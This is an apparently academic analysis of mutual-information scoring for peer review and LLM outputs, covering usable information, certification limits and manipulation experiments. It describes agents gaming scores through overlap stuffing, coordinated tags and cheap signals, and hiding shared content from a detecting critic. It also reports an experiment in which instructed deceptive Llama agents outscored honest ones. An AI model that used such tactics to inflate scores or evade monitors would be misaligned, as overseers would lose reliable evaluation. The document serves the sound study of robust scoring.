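Estimated scores behave less strangely if we think of them as measuring what a particular reader can get out of a text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define such a quantity. (The first author is Yilun Xu, not the Shengwei Xu of GEM.) They start with a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader is able to use. Each predictor $g$ in the set turns a response $x$, or no response at all (written $\varnothing$), into a probability distribution over references. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best predictor in the set:

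$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log g[X](Y)\bigr],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log g[\varnothing](Y)\bigr].$$

*Usable information*, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$, is the amount by which seeing the response lowers this uncertainty, from $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ to $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$.

For any forecast the reader can make, the set must contain a predictor that makes that forecast whatever the response is, so that the reader can ignore the response. With this condition, usable information is never negative, and it is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. The notation has an arrow because usable information need not be symmetric. For example, a reader with limited computing power can predict the product of two large primes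 from the primes, but not the primes from the product, because factoring is much harder than multiplying.

Processing can increase the information a limited reader can use. The main example in the 2020 paper is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with anything we might want to predict. But a person, or a program that analyses ordinary language, learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one. Decrypting the message therefore raises its usable information from about zero, even though decryption is a form of post-processing.

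The effect can also be calculated for the two reviewers who each accept half of all papers and agree on 90 per cent of them. The first now reports her verdict as a number from 1 to 4, choosing at random between 1 and 3 to reject and between 2 and 4 to accept. Her reader can only pick a cut-off and make one forecast for numbers below it and another for numbers above it. The best cut-off separates 1 from the rest (or 4 from the rest) and yields 0.17 bits about the second reviewer's verdict. If someone replaces odd numbers with 0 and even numbers with 1, the same reader gets 0.53 bits, although the mutual information is 0.53 bits both before and after the change.

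### Does this refute the theorem?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues describe usable information as violating the data processing inequality, and at one point speak of "invalidating" the theorem. The decryption example doesn't support so strong a claim, because the theorem is about mutual information, which decryption leaves unchanged. Decryption increases only usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses usable information to test datasets, replies that transforming the input can make existing information more usable but can't create new information. The 2020 paper's more careful claim, that the inequality is the wrong guide in machine learning because readers always have limits, seems right.

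A second reply is that the choice of processing function adds the extra information. In a blog post, Nottingham discusses an example from Pimentel and Cotterell in which someone subtracts the true mean of a distribution from each data point. The result is more useful than the original data, but only because whoever wrote the function already knew the mean and didn't have to estimate it from the data. Likewise, a language model learns to process text by training on far more data than it is later applied to.

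This objection applies to the subtracted mean but not to RSA. The public key already determines the private one, and anyone can check a proposed decryption by encrypting it again, so a reader with enough computing power can decrypt a message without outside knowledge. The distinction matters for a scorer because an agent that uses new facts about the source to rewrite its response is no longer post-processing, whereas one that only does some of the reader's computation still is.

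### Why clearer wording can raise a score

A language model that scores responses has limited ability to extract information from them, so its estimates are closer to usable information than to mutual information. Rewriting a response so that the model can interpret it more easily can therefore raise its score. The reviewer who rewrote her muddled reviews gained 0.20 this way. Xu and colleagues offer the same explanation for a small rise in GEM scores after rephrasing. Their prompt allowed the rephrasing model to reorganise a review, which may have made it easier to match with the reference.

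Splitting a reference into separate claims also helps the critic, although it adds no information. A critic may overlook a shared objection in the middle of a long review, but is less likely to miss it when checking that objection alone. The statement-level score agreed with human ratings better than TVD-MI did on three of the four datasets where Xu and colleagues compared them. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a score that counts claims is also less coarse than a yes-or-no answer.

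An editor may not mind if clearer reviews score higher, because authors also get less out of unclear ones. If she does mind, she can have a model rewrite every response clearly before scoring it, as GEM does. This removes the advantage of reviewers who polish their own text. It also brings the estimated score of an honest response closer to its true value, so reviewers have less to gain by manipulating their responses.

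Usable information measures how much the response improves on the best forecast the reader could make without it, so an empty response scores zero. GEM instead uses one fixed model's predictions, which may not be the best possible, so its average can be negative, or positive for a reviewer who only describes the layout of a review. Showing the model a few typical references in both passes should reduce these undeserved positive scores. For single pairs, even usable information can be negative, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value to mean that the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

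### How much a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos show that it is almost impossible to collect enough data to prove a large lower bound on Shannon information, so a scorer can't count on such a bound to avoid these problems.

They begin with estimators that use a critic. One common formula, due to Donsker and Varadhan, is the critic's average over matched pairs minus the logarithm of the average of $e^T$ over mismatched ones. Like the variational formula in the previous section, it never exceeds the true value if both averages are exact. But suppose the critic's values run from 0 to $F$, and consider an event that happens in one mismatched pair out of $N$. A sample of $N$ mismatched pairs misses this event at least a quarter of the time. If the critic returns $F$ when the event occurs, the event alone contributes $e^F/N$ to the average. A cautious estimator has to allow for that,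 so it can certify at most

$$F-\ln\frac{e^F}{N}=\ln N.$$

With 1,000 pairs that is 6.9 nats, however good the critic is. (Belghazi and colleagues had claimed in 2018 that their neural estimator needs far fewer samples than this implies, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.)

Their main theorem also covers other methods. If a procedure computes a lower bound on mutual information from $N\ge50$ samples, and that bound is correct at least 99 per cent of the time for every possible distribution, then the bound it reports is at most $2\ln N+5$ with probability at least 0.96, whatever the true mutual information is.

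The proof constructs a second distribution that is hard to tell from the real one using the data. It keeps the probabilities of the $kN^2$ most likely outcomes, where $k$ is a number we can choose, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next $kN^2$. The new distribution has only $2kN^2$ outcomes, so its entropy, and hence any mutual information, is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$. The outcomes in the altered part are so rare that a sample of size $N$ seldom contains any of them twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same under both distributions. Since the procedure must also be correct for the second distribution, it can rarely report more than $\ln(2kN^2)$ for the first.

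Robertson and Koyejo extended this argument to other $f$-divergences. Their ceiling, with $M=2kN^2$, is

$$\frac1M f(M)+\Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)f(0),$$

which is the $f$-mutual information of two identical variables that take $M$ equally likely values. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta-1/k$, where $\delta$ is the procedure's permitted rate of error. For $N=1{,}000$ and $k=20$, $M$ is 40 million and the ceilings are as follows.

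| Measure | Formula for the ceiling | Value | Largest possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon information | $\ln M$ | 17.5 nats | unlimited |
| Total variation | $1-1/M$ | 0.999999975 | 1 |

The restriction in the first row matters in practice. The estimate of 120 bits for related news articles is about 83 nats, and raising the ceiling that far would take about $2\times10^{17}$ pairs of articles. For estimating large amounts of information, McAllester and Stratos recommend the difference of entropies, which can be accurate without certifying anything.

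The theorem gives only a ceiling on the score that any procedure could certify, and there may be no procedure that comes near it. Robertson and Koyejo take the second row as a reason to prefer total variation, because they think it can certify large scores from few samples, but the theorem doesn't show that it can. The ceiling in that row also restricts almost nothing, because total-variation mutual information can't exceed 1 anyway.

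For free text, the procedures covered by the extended theorem cannot certify any mutual information above zero. Like the counting method in the previous section, they ignore the content of the texts. When every review is unique, unrelated texts from a large enough stock would almost always produce the same table of counts, and their mutual information is zero for every $f$. A procedure that must also be correct for those texts therefore has to report zero, for both total variation and Shannon information.

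The theorem also does not quantify how much an agent can gain by manipulation. Robertson and Koyejo read it as predicting that total-variation scores will resist manipulation better than logarithmic ones, but their experiments only partly support this. TVD-MI lost less of its ability to separate good responses from bad ones than a difference of entropies did, but GPPM, which is also logarithmic, lost the least.

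The better argument for total variation is that its critic takes the words themselves as input and returns bounded values. If the critic is fixed in advance, its expected score is a valid lower bound under every distribution, and the sample average quickly approaches that expected score. Suppose a critic scores 0.60 on 1,000 matched and 1,000 mismatched pairs, all drawn independently. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded values strays from its expectation, then gives 95 per cent confidence that the true value is at least 0.545. Usable information has a similar advantage. Xu, Zhao and colleagues show that the error of its estimate typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ if the set of predictors is not too rich and their log-probabilities are bounded.

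However, no sample of this kind can show that the true value is as low as 0.80. When every text is unique, each candidate could be an encrypted copy of its reference. The true value would then be practically 1, and the critic would have missed much of the connection. An editor who has measured an honest score of 0.60 therefore can't promise that manipulation will gain at most 0.20. After allowing for sampling error, she can defend a limit of $1-0.545=0.455$, and she can lower it only by finding a critic that gives honest responses a higher score.

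## Manipulations the guarantee does not cover

The data processing inequality limits an agent that can use only its own response. An agent with access to anything else may be able to raise its true mutual information with the reference, and a better critic won't prevent that. Even where the inequality holds, it concerns only how much information two responses share, but a scorer usually also wants responses to be true and useful.

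### Using more than one's own response

The condition $Y - X - X'$ fails once the agent learns something about the reference that its original response did not contain. The simplest case is a reviewer who reads the other review before she submits hers. In the fair-bit example, two reviewers each accept half of all papers and agree on 90 per cent of them. If one copies the other's verdict, the mutual information rises from 0.531 bits to 1 and the total-variation value from 0.40 to 0.50, although the copier has contributed nothing.

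An agent may also go back to the source. A reviewer who rereads the paper and finds a second error deserves a higher score, but she can also reread it to collect details that the other review is likely to mention, whether or not they are useful to the editor. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that this manipulation, called *overlap stuffing*, falls outside their guarantee and that their experiments did not test it.

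Suppose a reference contains ten claims. Six are judgements, and four are plain facts about the paper, such as the name of its method and the dataset it uses. A reviewer who reaches three of the same judgements gets 0.3 under the statement-level score, if her review supports no claims in the mismatched references. She then copies facts from the paper until her review covers all four, and her score rises to 0.7. A fourth matching judgement would have added only 0.1. Mismatched references cancel the effect of generic filler but not of these copied facts, because reviews of other papers mention other methods and datasets.

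A critic that compares whole responses may give a review a high score even for a single distinctive name, since that can be enough to show that two reviews concern the same paper. In Robertson and Koyejo's peer-review data, low-effort reviews scored 0.894 and faithful ones 0.901, probably because even a low-effort review names its subject. Their critic separated the two much better on news summaries, where low-effort responses scored 0.386 and faithful ones 0.702.

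Xu and colleagues partly defend GEM by telling GPT-4o, in the step that standardises style, to also leave out the paper's topic, methods and findings. That removes most stuffed details, but also some of the detail that makes a criticism valuable. A reviewer who finds the exact step where a proof fails may get the same summary as one who merely distrusts the proof.

Two agents can also agree to add shared information to their responses. If they toss one coin for every paper and both mention the result, their responses share an extra bit that has nothing to do with the paper. The incentive result in the second section does not cover this case because it requires agents to alter their responses separately. Agents don't need to communicate if each can derive the same mark from something they both see. Tags derived from the context raised scores when Robertson and Koyejo inserted them into responses.

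### Agreeing on something easy

The source itself may have a feature that is easy to agree on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, discuss students who grade one another's essays. Judging an essay takes careful reading, but a glance shows its length, its formatting and whether it is full of grammatical errors. Such an observation is a *cheap signal*, which in their model takes no effort, is the same for every student and is unrelated to the essay's quality.

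Suppose half of the essays are longer than five pages, and two students who read the same essay agree on its quality as often as the reviewers in the fair-bit example. The table shows the mutual information between their responses if both follow the same policy.

| Both students report | Mutual information (bits) | Total-variation value | Must they read the essay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| quality | 0.531 | 0.40 | yes |
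| length | 1 | 0.50 | no |
| quality and length | 1.531 | 0.65 | yes |

If one student reports quality and the other reports only length, both score zero. Honest grading is therefore still an equilibrium, but so is reporting only length, which gives both students higher scores for less work.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. If $X$ is everything a student noticed, it includes the length, so a report of quality alone is a processed version of $X$ that omits the length. By the inequality, a full report scores at least as high as a report of quality alone, even though the teacher wants only the quality.

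In free text, students can report both, as in the last row. Reading still adds 0.531 bits to the Shannon payment, but it adds only 0.15 to the total-variation payment, because length alone already distinguishes many essays. Reading adds even less to the total-variation payment when students can report a more specific signal that takes little effort to get. If there are 1,000 essays with different titles and both students copy the title, the total-variation value is 0.999 before either of them reads the essay, so reading can add at most 0.001.

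Gao and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution for a payer who sees only the reports and doesn't know in advance how the raters' observations are distributed. Under any payment rule, there are situations in which all raters do better by reporting the signal that takes little effort to observe. Suppose raters could honestly report either of two kinds of observation in equilibrium, and the rule pays more for the first. That suits a payer who wants the first. But another payer using the same rule may want the second and consider the first irrelevant, and his raters would still prefer to report the first. The reports don't show which payer is using the rule. This result doesn't contradict earlier proofs that honesty pays best, including Kong and Schoenebeck's, because they assume that each rater has only one observation per item.

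### Removing what anyone could know

If the scorer can name the cheap signal, it is possible to stop paying for it. Let $Z$ be something that anyone could learn without much effort, such as the length of an essay or the abstract of a paper. The score then measures what the candidate reveals about the reference to someone who already knows $Z$. Lu and colleagues do this in the synopsis version of GPPM, and Xu and colleagues do it in GEM-S, the corresponding version of GEM. The GEM-S score is

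$$\text{GEM-S}(x,y,z)=\log p_\phi(y\mid x,z)-\log p_\phi(y\mid z),$$

and its average estimates the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y\mid Z)$.

The data processing inequality has a version for this case. If $p(x'\mid x,y,z)=p(x'\mid x,z)$, then

$$I(X';Y\mid Z)\le I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

For any fixed abstract $z$, the agent's rewriting is ordinary post-processing, so the original theorem applies. Averaging over all abstracts gives the result. Under the condition, the agent may use $Z$ freely while rewriting, so copying from the abstract can no longer raise the true score. A response made from the abstract alone has zero conditional mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove the inequality for the estimated score up to an error $\varepsilon$, under the same strong assumption about the language model's accuracy as for GEM.

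When $Z$ is the length of the essay, the three mutual informations in the table become 0.531, 0 and 0.531 bits. The student who only looks at the length now earns nothing, but reading is worth as much as before. Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for their two mechanisms when the synopsis contains exactly what a low-effort reviewer would use. Conditioning on the synopsis then lowers the reward for low effort to the reward for no effort, and the guaranteed reward for going from low to high effort stays the same.

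Conditioning on the essay's length can save the teacher money. Suppose reading an essay takes \$53 worth of effort and adds 0.531 bits. The teacher must then pay about \$100 per bit to make reading worthwhile. At that rate, a student who checks only the essay's length collects \$100 if her classmate's report includes the length, but she gets nothing if the score is conditioned on length.

In practice, conditioning reduces the credit for content that takes little effort to produce, but doesn't remove all of it. Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews with reviews that a language model had written from the abstract alone. The average score fell by 0.19 standard deviations under GEM and by 0.57 when the scoring prompt included the abstract.

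The main difficulty is deciding what to include in $Z$. A reviewer who skims the introduction and conclusion gets information with little effort that the abstract doesn't contain, and a private arrangement between two agents won't be in any synopsis. In 2018, Kong and Schoenebeck addressed some of these cases by asking raters to report the low-effort information as well as their judgement, and conditioning on those reports.

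The choice of $Z$ also affects the ranking of reviewers. Xu and colleagues ranked language models and human reviewers by their reviews of the same papers. Several models beat the human reviewers both under GEM and when $Z$ was the abstract. When $Z$ also included a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. The score of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus fell from 25.8 under GEM to 11.5 with the abstract and 5.9 with the summary added. Xu and colleagues suspect that strong models retrieve points the authors have already made, while human reviewers don't repeat them. If so, all three rankings are legitimate but measure different abilities, and an editor has to decide which ability matters.

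A further problem arises if $Z$ identifies the source. Every abstract in a collection of papers is different, so fixing the abstract fixes the paper. Reviews written separately are independent once the paper is fixed, so their conditional mutual information would be exactly zero. A positive value makes sense only if the probabilities used to compute it leave many papers possible given the abstract, as a language model's usually do. But if the model memorised the paper and its reviews during training, it can predict the reference review without the candidate review, and even an excellent candidate will score close to zero.

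### Shared information and truth

In some circumstances a high score does guarantee that a response contains information about the truth. Let $Q$ be the correct verdict on a paper, and suppose that each reviewer's mistakes are independent of the other's. Then $X - Q - Y$ is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality gives

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Q).$$

The candidate therefore carries at least as much information about the correct verdict as about the reference. If the two reviewers in the fair-bit example are equally accurate and err independently, each must be right about 95 per cent of the time for them to agree 90 per cent of the time. Each reviewer's verdict then carries 0.70 bits of information about the correct verdict, compared with the 0.53 bits that the two reviewers' verdicts share.

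False statements can still carry information about the truth. For example, a reviewer who flips every verdict keeps her full score.

If reviewers make the same mistakes, the bound no longer holds. Suppose two reviewers accept every paper whose proof looks convincing, while a third checks the proofs. If half of the proofs look convincing and how they look is unrelated to whether they are correct, the first two reviewers' decisions have one bit of mutual information. The third reviewer's decisions have no mutual information with either of theirs, even though she is the only one who judges the proofs correctly.

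A dissenter can recover her score if she knows what misled the others. For example, she can write "The proof looks convincing, but one step is false," which predicts their praise and also gives the correct verdict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) similarly argue in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. But this helps only dissenters who understand the common mistake and mention it, so someone who gives only the right answer may still score badly.

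Qiu and colleagues score language models with much the same formula as GEM, and call the model that supplies the probabilities the expert. Their theory covers one deceptive participant among honest ones, but not a group of deceivers. To test groups, they ran four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but deceivers scored higher when they made up at least half the group.

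A much smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, still gave the honest participants higher scores when half of the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others did not change. With this expert, participants generally scored higher when honest, whatever the number of deceivers. This comparison is closer to the theorem, which is about one agent's choice between two reports and does not guarantee that an honest agent outscores a dishonest one.

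The scores seem to track correct answers better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues found correlations between average score and average accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Widely shared misconceptions or errors in the expert's predictions could produce the negative correlation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

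A response's score also depends on which peer responses it is compared with. Robertson and Koyejo used GPT-4o-mini to write nearly all the responses they compared. Human-written news summaries scored 0.636, below the model's faithful summaries (0.702) and just above summaries it had rewritten as conspiracy theories (0.623). Xu and colleagues warn that if all the references come from one language model, that model may unfairly receive the highest score.

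### Critics that read meaning and references that people trust

One reply is that a real critic doesn't treat words as arbitrary symbols, so it can penalise a reviewer who always flips her verdicts. A fixed critic that counts only agreement as evidence of a common source does this, as does Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. An ideal critic for total variation would instead learn that she flips them and count disagreement as evidence. Even with a fixed critic, the penalty disappears if both reviewers flip their verdicts.

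The critic must also be asked whether two responses agree. If it is asked only whether they have the same source, a false response may score very well. Robertson and Koyejo's reviews with altered results scored 0.893, almost as much as the faithful reviews, because they were still recognisably about the same papers. In news summaries, altering the facts lowered the score from 0.702 to 0.371, perhaps because a short summary consists almost entirely of facts.

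The scorer can also take the reference from a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant who reads the essays and ignores their length. Students then gain nothing by reporting length, and their shared mistakes no longer raise their scores. The assistant may still make mistakes, but these matter less if they are unrelated to the students' mistakes. To penalise inverted reports as well, the scorer has to reward agreement with the assistant, not just shared information.

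Gao and colleagues show that if trusted evaluators check only a few essays because they are expensive, paying for shared information on the rest can be worse than paying a flat fee. Suppose a teaching assistant is the trusted evaluator, checks a share $p$ of the essays, and agrees with an honest student 90 per cent of the time. The payment is agreement minus chance agreement, and each student would need 0.1 on the same scale to make up for the effort of reading.

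With a flat fee for unchecked essays, honest grading raises a student's expected payment by $0.4p$, so it is worth the effort if $p$ is at least 25 per cent. If the payment for an unchecked essay instead depends on the classmate's report, two honest students each get $0.4-0.1=0.3$ after subtracting $0.1$ for the effort of reading, while two students who report length each get $0.5(1-p)$. Honest grading is then better for the pair only if $p$ is at least 40 per cent. This payment rewards classmates for agreeing on length, so the assistant has to check more essays to outweigh that reward.

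Gao and colleagues prove that the flat fee needs fewer checks than every applicable peer-prediction rule they knew of. It also makes honesty a dominant strategy, because a student's payment no longer depends on her classmates. These results are a strong argument against mutual-information payments where trusted evaluators exist and agents can coordinate on low-effort signals that the payer can't identify. The argument is weaker where nobody can judge the responses reliably, which is the situation Robertson and Koyejo designed their score for.

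### What a low score leaves open

The inequality sets no lower limit on the score. A reviewer who understands every paper perfectly can still write "accept" on every form, and her reports will then share no information with anyone else's. Because her reports are a processed version of her knowledge, she knows at least as much as the score shows, but she may know far more, even if the score is low.

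Although an agent that wants a high payment has no reason to withhold content, an agent that expects to lose something by appearing well informed or connected to another agent does, and the payment may be too small to outweigh that loss. Such an agent can discard content or hide it from the critic, and the score alone doesn't distinguish either from honest ignorance.

Suppose an investigator uses a critic to find pairs of responses that share content, and one pair in ten does. On ordinary text, the critic detects 90 per cent of such pairs and wrongly flags 4 per cent of unrelated ones. If it doesn't flag a pair, the probability that the pair shares content appears to fall from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. But if the agents have hidden what they share and the critic detects only 5 per cent of hidden cases, the probability falls only to 9.9 per cent, and the investigator learns almost nothing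 from the negative result. Tests on ordinary text don't measure this drop in detection, because nobody was hiding anything in that text.

Rewriting all responses in a standard style before scoring them doesn't solve the problem, because the rewriting can erase content that depends on the exact wording, and the critic then can't detect it. Rewriting has a separate benefit if later readers receive only the rewritten text, because by the data processing inequality they can't recover what it erased.

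### Informative but not useful

A mutual-information score gives equal credit to every bit of information about the reference, whatever its subject. Suppose that half of all papers have an odd number of pages and that the main theorem is true in half of them. Two reviewers who both report whether a paper's page count is odd then share as much information as two who agree perfectly on whether its main theorem is true, although the second kind of agreement is more useful to an editor.

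Mutual-information scores do not penalize length. Deleting a passage is post-processing, so the inequality implies that it can never increase a response's mutual information with the reference. A reviewer paid for true mutual information might as well attach all her notes, since irrelevant ones would not lower her payment and any that matched the other review would raise it. The editor would then have to read them all.

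A word limit forces a reviewer to choose which points to include, but she may not choose in the editor's interest. She will favour points that the other reviewer is likely to mention, even over a serious flaw that only she has noticed.

Mutual information doesn't measure readability. A review in a language the editor can't read may share as much information with the reference as a good translation would. Scores estimated with a language model favour text that is clear to the model, but that text may not be clear to the editor.

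Shared information and usefulness do tend to go together in practice. Xu and colleagues scored about 180 reviews that students in a machine-learning class had written of one another's project proposals, and compared the scores with an instructor's grades of A, B or C. The rank correlation with the grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. An LLM judge that rated the reviews directly did slightly better, at 0.54, which is unsurprising because its prompt asked about qualities such as coverage and constructiveness. GEM's correlation fell to 0.27 when a Llama model replaced GPT-4o in standardising the reviews.

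Robertson and Koyejo recommend using their score alongside domain-specific judgement, not as a ranking on its own. If an LLM judge provides that judgement, the combined score can account for relevance and readability, but an agent can again raise part of it by polishing its style.

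## Experiments with manipulated responses

Proofs can only limit how much manipulation raises an estimated score. Researchers can measure the actual effect by altering responses, scoring them again and comparing the results. Xu and colleagues did this with peer reviews when they introduced GEM in 2024. They deleted every other sentence, had a language model fill the gaps from the remaining text, padded reviews with empty sentences, and had a model rephrase reviews. Rephrasing and padding could raise an LLM judge's ratings. According to their 2026 study, rephrasing had not significantly raised GEM scores for reviews from the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

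Two later studies compared several scores on many more kinds of text and report their results as Cohen's d and AUC. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a random member of the better group outscores a random member of the worse one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

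### Thirty ways to respond to one source

Robertson and Koyejo used ten datasets: two of German sentences to translate into English, seven of texts to summarise and one of papers to review. For each source text, GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly 30 responses, each under a different prompt. In one prompt they asked for a faithful summary of a news article, and in another for a poetic one. In others they told the model to change numbers and outcomes subtly, to hint at a conspiracy, or to write three bullet points of at most five words each. For the peer reviews, the model first took notes following its assigned strategy, then turned them into a review with the same seven headings every time.

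Robertson and Koyejo counted faithful and merely stylised responses as good faith, and distorted and lazy ones as problematic. The division is debatable in places. For example, they counted a review that glosses over a paper's limitations as good faith and a translation in words a child could understand as problematic. Their preregistered plan had four groups and three datasets, and they disclose that they later changed both numbers.

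The table gives Cohen's d between the two groups. The last two columns give the AUC for a different task, distinguishing a pair of faithful responses from a pair in which one is problematic.

| Dataset | ROUGE or BLEU, d | TVD-MI, d | Judge with source, d | Judge without source, d | TVD-MI, AUC | Judge with source, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (translation) | 0.93 | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 | 0.710 | 0.654 |
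| Opus Books (translation) | 1.22 | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 | 0.703 | 0.743 |
| SAMSum (dialogues) | 0.11 | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.754 | 0.655 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.86 | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| Multi-News | 0.88 | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 | 0.755 | 0.726 |
| BillSum (legislation) | 0.91 | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 | 0.732 | 0.675 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.61 | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 | 0.762 | 0.686 |
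| Reddit TIFU (anecdotes) | 0.13 | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| XSum (news) | 0.29 | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| ICLR (peer reviews) | −0.12 | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 | 0.544 | 0.483 |

Robertson and Koyejo set an effect size of d = 0.5 as the threshold for success. TVD-MI, GPPM and the formula behind GEM reach it on all ten datasets, while ROUGE or BLEU reaches it on six. The judge, which is the same GPT-4o-mini that serves as TVD-MI's critic, reaches it on four when it isn't shown the source. (The paper's text gives six, which is the count if one includes the two datasets with a large effect in the wrong direction.) On three datasets the judge significantly preferred the problematic responses. Without the source, it has nothing to check a fluent but false response against. For example, it gave peer reviews that misrepresent the reviewed paper's method a score of 0.913,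 slightly above the 0.909 it gave faithful reviews.

The judge passes on nine datasets when it has the source, and it beats TVD-MI on two. TVD-MI therefore has a large advantage over a judge that also lacks the source, and a smaller, less consistent one over a judge that has it.

### Why d is so large and AUC so modest

Two bell-shaped distributions six standard deviations apart would give an AUC of practically 1. TVD-MI's best AUC is 0.772, which corresponds to a separation of about one standard deviation (d ≈ 1).

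The d values and the AUC measure different things. The d values compare the average of about 15 good-faith responses with the average of about 15 problematic ones, source by source, and averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose single responses from the two groups differ by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that d is 1 for single responses. The difference between two averages of 15 has a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so the same data give a d of 2.7. Each TVD-MI score in the d columns also uses comparisons with many other responses, while the AUC uses one pair at a time and a critic with only three possible labels, so many pairs tie.

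An editor who wants to know whether one reviewer cheated on one paper should use the AUC, while someone comparing two language models over hundreds of sources can rely more on d.

For peer reviews, the AUC is 0.544, barely better than guessing, and the other scores do worse, at 0.484 for GEM's formula and 0.417 for GPPM. TVD-MI scored reviews with altered results almost the same as faithful ones (0.893 against 0.901), but scored reviews that misrepresent the method lower, at 0.758. The judge with access to the paper separated reviews with altered results from faithful ones more clearly (0.565 against 0.698).

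Robertson and Koyejo attribute the poor result to compression, since a review is about a twentieth of the length of the paper. They had predicted that detection would decline steadily as compression increased, but they found a curve that peaks when the source is about ten times as long as the response. The decline after the peak depends almost entirely on one dataset. TVD-MI still reaches a d of 6.69 on XSum, where the source is 18.5 times as long as the summary, and drops only for the peer reviews, where the ratio is 20.2. The shared template and the critic's question explain that drop at least as well as compression does.

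Length may also explain some of the scores' success elsewhere. In the news data, faithful summaries averaged 106 words and ultra-concise ones averaged 15. Robertson and Koyejo report that their scores' correlations with length stay below 0.4 and call this weak, but length would still have some influence if a correlation were close to 0.4.

They repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, as critic and judge. They also added the cosine similarity of embeddings, which the main experiment did not include.

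| Dataset | Embedding similarity | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus Books, 30 sources | 2.23 | 1.85 | 4.74 | 0.41 |
| PubMed, 100 sources | 3.28 | 6.71 | 9.68 | 4.81 |

On Opus Books, embedding similarity does better than TVD-MI, although with 30 sources the margins of error (over 1 on each figure) are much larger than the gap. On PubMed, TVD-MI does clearly better. A literary translation of a sentence has to convey nearly everything in the original, so good translations resemble each other closely and embedding similarity works well, whereas two good summaries can differ far more. Eight of the ten datasets have no comparison with embeddings, and ROUGE is a weak baseline, so the experiment does not show how often a mutual-information score beats the best alternative that needs little compute.

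### Adding surface patterns

The prompts in the main experiment change the content of the responses. In a separate test, Robertson and Koyejo kept the content and changed only the surface text, in four ways: switching the case of every fifth character, standardising the format and inserting six-character tags, appending a fixed run of the letter X, and inserting three-character markers at regular intervals. They ran this test only on Reddit TIFU, the dataset on which TVD-MI had its highest d and AUC.

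| Change | Change in TVD-MI score | AUC: TVD-MI | GEM's formula | GPPM | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.772 | 0.689 | 0.638 | 0.655 | |
| case switched | +0.070 | 0.707 | 0.618 | 0.562 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| format and tags | +0.077 | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| padding | +0.029 | 0.759 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| markers | +0.113 | 0.714 | 0.552 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

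TVD-MI's AUC stays above 0.70 and above every rival's throughout. Its Cohen's d drops by 1.48 on average, about a fifth of its starting value, while GEM's formula loses more than half of its starting value. The abstract contrasts this with judges at "near chance", but that is true only of the judge without the source. That judge has a d of 0.05 on this dataset before any manipulation, so manipulation did not cause its near-chance performance. The performance of the judge with the source holds up under two of the four changes and falls sharply only with the inserted markers.

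In the second column, all four changes raised the TVD-MI score, which appears to conflict with the data processing inequality. However, the smallest rise is within its margin of error (0.05).

The scores for tags and markers may have risen because these changes added information about the source. The paper describes the tags as "context-dependent" and the markers as "context-derived", but doesn't specify the context. If a program computes them from the source, two responses to the same source receive the same tag. The tag then identifies the source, the true mutual information rises, and the theorem does not apply because the change used more than the response. If the program computes them from the response alone, the change is post-processing and the rise is an estimation error. These two changes produced the two largest rises, which fits the first explanation but doesn't establish it.

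Switched capitals do not depend on the source under any reading, and a reader can undo them, so the true information should be almost unchanged. The rise of 0.070 must therefore come from the critic, the calculation, or chance. The calculation is a plausible cause because the 870 comparisons the paper counts per source cannot include shuffled pairs. A critic may well judge two texts related more readily when both have the same odd capitals, and only shuffled pairs with the same capitals would cancel that gain.

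The test also alters good and bad responses alike, so it shows whether a score can still rank responses when all of them contain the same pattern. This matters to somebody who receives text in an unusual format, but the test doesn't measure what an agent gains by being the only one to alter its response.

### A common test for all the scores

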